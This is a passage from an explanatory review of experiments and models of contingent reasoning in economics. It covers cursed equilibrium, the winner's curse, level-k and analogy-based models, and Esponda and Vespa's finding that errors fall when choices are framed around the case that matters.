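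One of the problems was an auction in which the subject had nothing to infer about the object. It was worth $5.50 to her, and she received $3 if she lost. She could bid any whole number of dollars from 1 to 8 against a computer that was equally likely to bid $0.50, $4.50 or $8.50, and the winner paid the loser's bid. All her possible bids beat $0.50 and lost to $8.50, so her choice mattered only if the computer bid $4.50. Winning would then earn her $1, less than the $3 for losing, so it was best to bid $4 or less.

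Some subjects saw the problem in its usual form. Others read what they would receive in the cases where their bid made no difference, then chose a bid for the case in which the computer bid $4.50, without knowing whether it had. Esponda and Vespa used the same two formats for the committee vote and for three sets of gambles, with 742 students who each faced one problem in one format.

| Problem | Errors in the usual format | Errors when asked about the case that matters |
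|---|---|---|
| Auction | 32% | 13% |
| Committee vote | 85% | 46% |
| Ellsberg's urn | 58% | 28% |
| Allais's gambles, common ratio | 50% | 25% |
| Allais's gambles, common consequence | 19% | 29% |

In the last three rows, an error is a pair of choices that contradict each other. In Daniel Ellsberg's problem, for example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or blue in unknown proportions. People first choose between winning $10 if a red or blue ball is drawn and winning it if a yellow or blue ball is drawn. They then choose between winning on red alone and winning on yellow alone. Within each question, a blue ball pays the same under both options, so someone who bets on red in one question should bet on red in the other. Most people instead choose yellow or blue in the first question and red in the second. Economists usually explain this by a dislike of unknown odds, but such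 contradictions halved when people chose on the assumption that the ball was not blue.

The increase in the last row could be due to chance. Errors fell by about half or more in the other four problems, although only the committee vote requires people to learn from another player's action. People's difficulty with imagined cases is therefore much broader than underinference.

Simply pointing out the relevant event reduced errors much less. Another 71 students read which event mattered and what they would earn if it did not happen, but then chose in the usual way. Errors fell from 85 to 78 percent in the vote and from 58 to 44 percent in Ellsberg's problem, and neither fall was statistically clear. To improve much, people apparently had to choose as if the event had happened. Similarly, in the earlier voting experiment, most people correctly answered leading questions about the computers but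 kept voting wrongly.

Niederle and Vespa use such improvements to define a failure of contingent thinking. A person has this problem if she chooses well only after the presentation directs her to the relevant cases. Someone who still chooses badly has some other difficulty. As of 2023 they knew of no direct test of this kind in common-value auctions. An experimenter could run one by telling a bidder that her signal is higher than her computer rival's before asking for her bid. If she then bid sensibly, her earlier overbidding would have come from not thinking about that case.

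In a college-application experiment by Alex Rees-Jones, Ran Shorrer and Chloe Tergiman, a rejection carries information. College A is worth $10 to a student, B is worth $5 and C is worth $2.50. A single test score, equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99, decides every application. A requires at least 50, B requires at least 45 and C accepts everyone. A student may apply to two colleges and attends the better of those that accept her.

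Her chance of getting into B is 55 percent before she knows her score. But B matters only if A rejects her, in which case her score is below 50 and her chance at B is just 10 percent. Applying to A and B is worth

50% × 10 + 5% × 5 = $5.25

on average, while applying to A and C is worth $6.25. About half the subjects applied to A and B, even though people preferred the safer gamble when they could see the chances and payoffs of both applications.

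Subjects might have thought that the two colleges' decisions were unrelated, or they might never have imagined being rejected by A. Niederle and Vespa point out that these mistakes call for different advice. Colleges could remind people who make the first mistake that all the colleges use the same exam, and ask those who make the second to choose a fallback as if A had already rejected them.

### What rival models predict

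In the level-k model, a one-step reasoner infers nothing from others' actions. The model predicts that she will change her behaviour when she knows exactly how a computer opponent will act, but many overbidders didn't. It also predicts that she will ignore other people's earlier guesses about an urn, which most people follow at least partly. People who reason further may learn from others, so the model can fit a mixture of behaviour if researchers are free to choose how many people reason at each level.

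The quantal response model explains why people bid too much when overbidding costs them almost nothing. It does less well at explaining expensive mistakes, such as the many bids of 99 in the two-value card game, and the better results in the Dutch auction.

Another idea, from Shengwu Li, is that people can recognise a best choice when it is obviously dominant, meaning its worst possible result is at least as good as the best result of any alternative. This fits ascending auctions in which bidders know what the object is worth to them. It doesn't fit the simplest committee vote, with one computer that always votes red, because few people vote blue even though doing so guarantees the prize.

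Cohen and Li compare models that extend cursedness to games in which people act in turn. Their example is the losing deal between Ann and Bob, with payments a third as large in state 2 as in the other states. Ann, who knows only that the state is 2 or 3, would accept if her χ were above ½. In the second column of the table, she answers after seeing Bob accept. In the third, they answer at the same time, but a player with nothing at stake picks the state at random, whereas chance determines it in the first two versions.

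| Model | Both answer at once | Ann sees Bob accept | A player picks the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard equilibrium | No trade | No trade | No trade |
| Fully cursed equilibrium | Trade | Trade | No trade |
| Sequential cursed equilibrium | Trade | No trade | Trade |
| Cursed sequential equilibrium, χ of ½ or more | Trade | Trade | Does not apply |
| Cursed sequential equilibrium, χ below ½ | No trade | No trade | Does not apply |

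In the third column, cursed equilibrium's prediction for Ann depends on whether a player or a random device picks the state. It should not, because she knows just as much either way. The difference arises because people in the formal model can neglect only the information that others have at the start of the game, and not what those others later learn about another player's move. Eyster and Rabin recognised this feature as artificial. Cohen and Li's sequential model treats both kinds of information alike.

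The sequential model fits the improvement among voters and traders, but it does not explain why people still learn too little from guesses they have seen. Meng-Jhang Fong, Po-Hsuan Lin and Thomas Palfrey proposed the model in the last two rows. As Cohen and Li describe it, people at each stage of a game partly ignore the link between others' actions and their information, so they learn slowly from what they see. Their model fits the reluctance to follow others' guesses, but it implies that seeing an action should help people no more than imagining it.

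Each model therefore captures one of the two effects that Aina and colleagues measured. To capture both, a model would have to assume that people neglect evidence they see to some degree and evidence they imagine to a greater degree. That is plausible, but it would add another adjustable parameter to models that already fit many results only loosely.

### Grouping situations and following chains

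Jehiel, in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, explains cursedness by what people have had the chance to learn. In his model, people group situations, learn how others behave on average in each group, and expect that average behaviour in every situation in the group. For example, a car buyer might know only that half of all owners sell. If she groups owners of good cars with owners of lemons, she expects both to sell half the time and is fully cursed.

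Jehiel represents partial understanding with finer groups. For example, a buyer with better records might know how lemon owners behave but group fair cars with excellent ones. He objects that Eyster and Rabin don't explain how anyone could form the beliefs that a χ between 0 and 1 describes. To mix the average behaviour with the true behaviour of each type of owner, the buyer would need to know the true behaviour, and then she could just respond to it.

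Announcing a computer's exact rule often does not remove the error, although it should if coarse records were the whole explanation. Jehiel also allows for people who group situations because some features stand out or because grouping makes learning easier. They might keep doing so after reading the rule, but researchers would then need to find out how people group situations before the model could predict their behavior.

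*Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking* (Ellis and Spiegler, 2026) instead models people who cannot follow a chain of inferences to its end. In Avery and Kagel's second-price auction, the object's value is the sum of two numbers between 1 and 4, and each bidder sees one of them. You see a 2 and bid 4, and your rival also bids twice his number. To judge what winning is worth, you have to work out how likely you are to win, what winning implies about your rival's bid, and what that bid implies about his number. If you win, his number is below 2, so it averages 1.5 and the object is worth 3.5 on average.

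In Ellis and Spiegler's main example, a bidder correctly judges her chance of winning but infers nothing from a win that has not yet happened. With these numbers, she would still think her rival's number averages 2.5 and the object is worth 4.5. A fully cursed bidder makes the same mistake about the value but knows what she will pay. Ellis and Spiegler's bidder also fails to revise her forecast of her rival's bid, so she would expect to pay 5 on average, more than her own bid. Asking bidders what they expect to pay if they win could help show which model describes them better.

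In an ascending auction, a bidder sees when her rival leaves and needs only one more step to infer his number. The model therefore correctly predicts that people do better in that format. Ellis and Spiegler also connect the takeover game with the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and the host opens another that he knows has no prize. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three, but people in experiments often fail to work this out. The prize's location and the contestant's pick together determine which door the host can open, just as a company's value and the buyer's offer determine whether the seller accepts. More people solve a version of the takeover game in which the buyer faces two firms of known value and these relationships are different.

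The model's weakness is that it lets researchers choose which inferences a person can make. For simple chains of cause and effect, however, it firmly predicts that anyone who draws the right inference about a distant link will also be right about the nearer ones.

### Experienced players and the equilibrium assumption

Cursed equilibrium assumes that players know how often others take each action. Experienced players are the most likely to know this, but they also tend to make the error less. Cohen and Li quote the economist Drew Fudenberg, who concluded in 2006 from this pattern that the curse, "while real, is not an equilibrium phenomenon". Dyer, Kagel and Levin had reached a similar view in 1989 after testing construction executives. They expected the winner's curse to be strongest in new markets and in markets where participants come and go.

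The objection is strongest for auctions, though some of the improvement there came from people leaving after they lost money. It is weaker for the takeover game and the betting games, where experience changed behaviour very little, and in settings where people see only selected results, as real committees often do. *Behavioral Equilibrium*, a 2008 model by Ignacio Esponda, describes people who stay wrong in the long run because they do not allow for this selection, so the mistake could well persist in equilibrium.

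Cohen and Li's more recent model, cursed rationalizability, deals with inexperienced people. It first rules out any action that would not make sense to a cursed person no matter what she expected others to do. It then rules out actions that make sense only if others take an action already ruled out, and repeats this step until it can't rule out any more.

They illustrate it with a choice about whether to enter a market. The state is good with probability ¾ and bad with probability ¼. The first player knows the state. She gains 1 by entering in the good state and loses 1 by entering in the bad one, so she enters only when the state is good. The second player chooses at the same time without knowing the state. He gets nothing if he stays out. If he enters, his payoff is as follows:

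| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| First player takes part | 1 | 1 |
| First player stays out | −1 | −5 |

The first player stays out only in the bad state, so entry is really worth

¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−5) = −½,

and the second player should stay out. If he is fully cursed, he too expects the first player to stay out a quarter of the time, but he does not connect her absence with the bad state. He thinks that entering without her would cost him

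¾ × (−1) + ¼ × (−5) = −2

on average. He therefore values entry at

¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−2) = +¼,

and enters. If he is cursed to degree χ, he values entry at −½ + ¾χ and enters when χ is above ⅔.

A cursed player can make this mistake without a record of past play, because he can work out from the first player's payoffs what she will do. The level-k model instead predicts that a one-step reasoner who thinks the first player takes part half the time will value entry at −½ and stay out. He would enter only if he thought she took part at least two thirds of the time. A two-step reasoner understands when she takes part and, unlike a cursed player, draws the right conclusion from it, so he stays out whatever he assumes about unthinking players. If people entered even after showing that they knew what the first player would do, that would be evidence for cursedness and against level-k reasoning.

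Cursed rationalizability permits more kinds of behaviour than cursed equilibrium because it does not require people's forecasts to be correct. In another of Cohen and Li's games, two people can each bet on a state or take a safe payment. In every cursed equilibrium both take the safe payment, whatever χ is. Under cursed rationalizability, people with a χ of ½ or more might bet, because they can hold expectations about each other that could not all be true at once. The model makes sharper predictions in games where each person has more reason to take a higher action if others do. In these games, its highest and lowest predictions are cursed equilibria.

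### Is χ a personal trait?

There is little direct evidence on whether a person's χ stays the same across tasks, as Eyster and Rabin's proposed test would require. The indirect evidence mostly suggests that it does not, since even within either the committee vote or Louis's game, no single χ fits the people who did well only when they could see others' actions.

Esponda and Vespa come closest to comparing behavior across tasks. They gave 119 people several versions of each of their five problems, in both formats, and checked whether the same people chose well in different problems. In the usual format, the correlation between choosing well in the auction and in the committee vote was only 0.20, so people who made one mistake were only slightly more likely to make the other. The correlation rose to 0.42 when the questions were about the case that mattered. It does not directly measure χ, because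 the auction involved no information about the object for a cursed person to neglect.

*Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) examines the stability of level-k reasoning by comparing how many steps the same people reason in two games. In a beauty contest, players try to guess a fraction of the average guess. In the 11–20 game, players ask for between 11 and 20 units of money and earn a bonus for asking for exactly one less than their opponent. When the steps were inferred from people's choices, there was no correlation between the two games (−0.02). When the steps were inferred from messages explaining those choices, the correlation was about 0.26 or 0.27, depending on how the researchers classified the messages, and neither figure quite reached the usual standard of statistical significance.

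Different lines of reasoning can lead to the same choice, so people's reasoning may be more stable than their choices suggest. The same could be true of χ, which researchers almost always estimate from choices alone.
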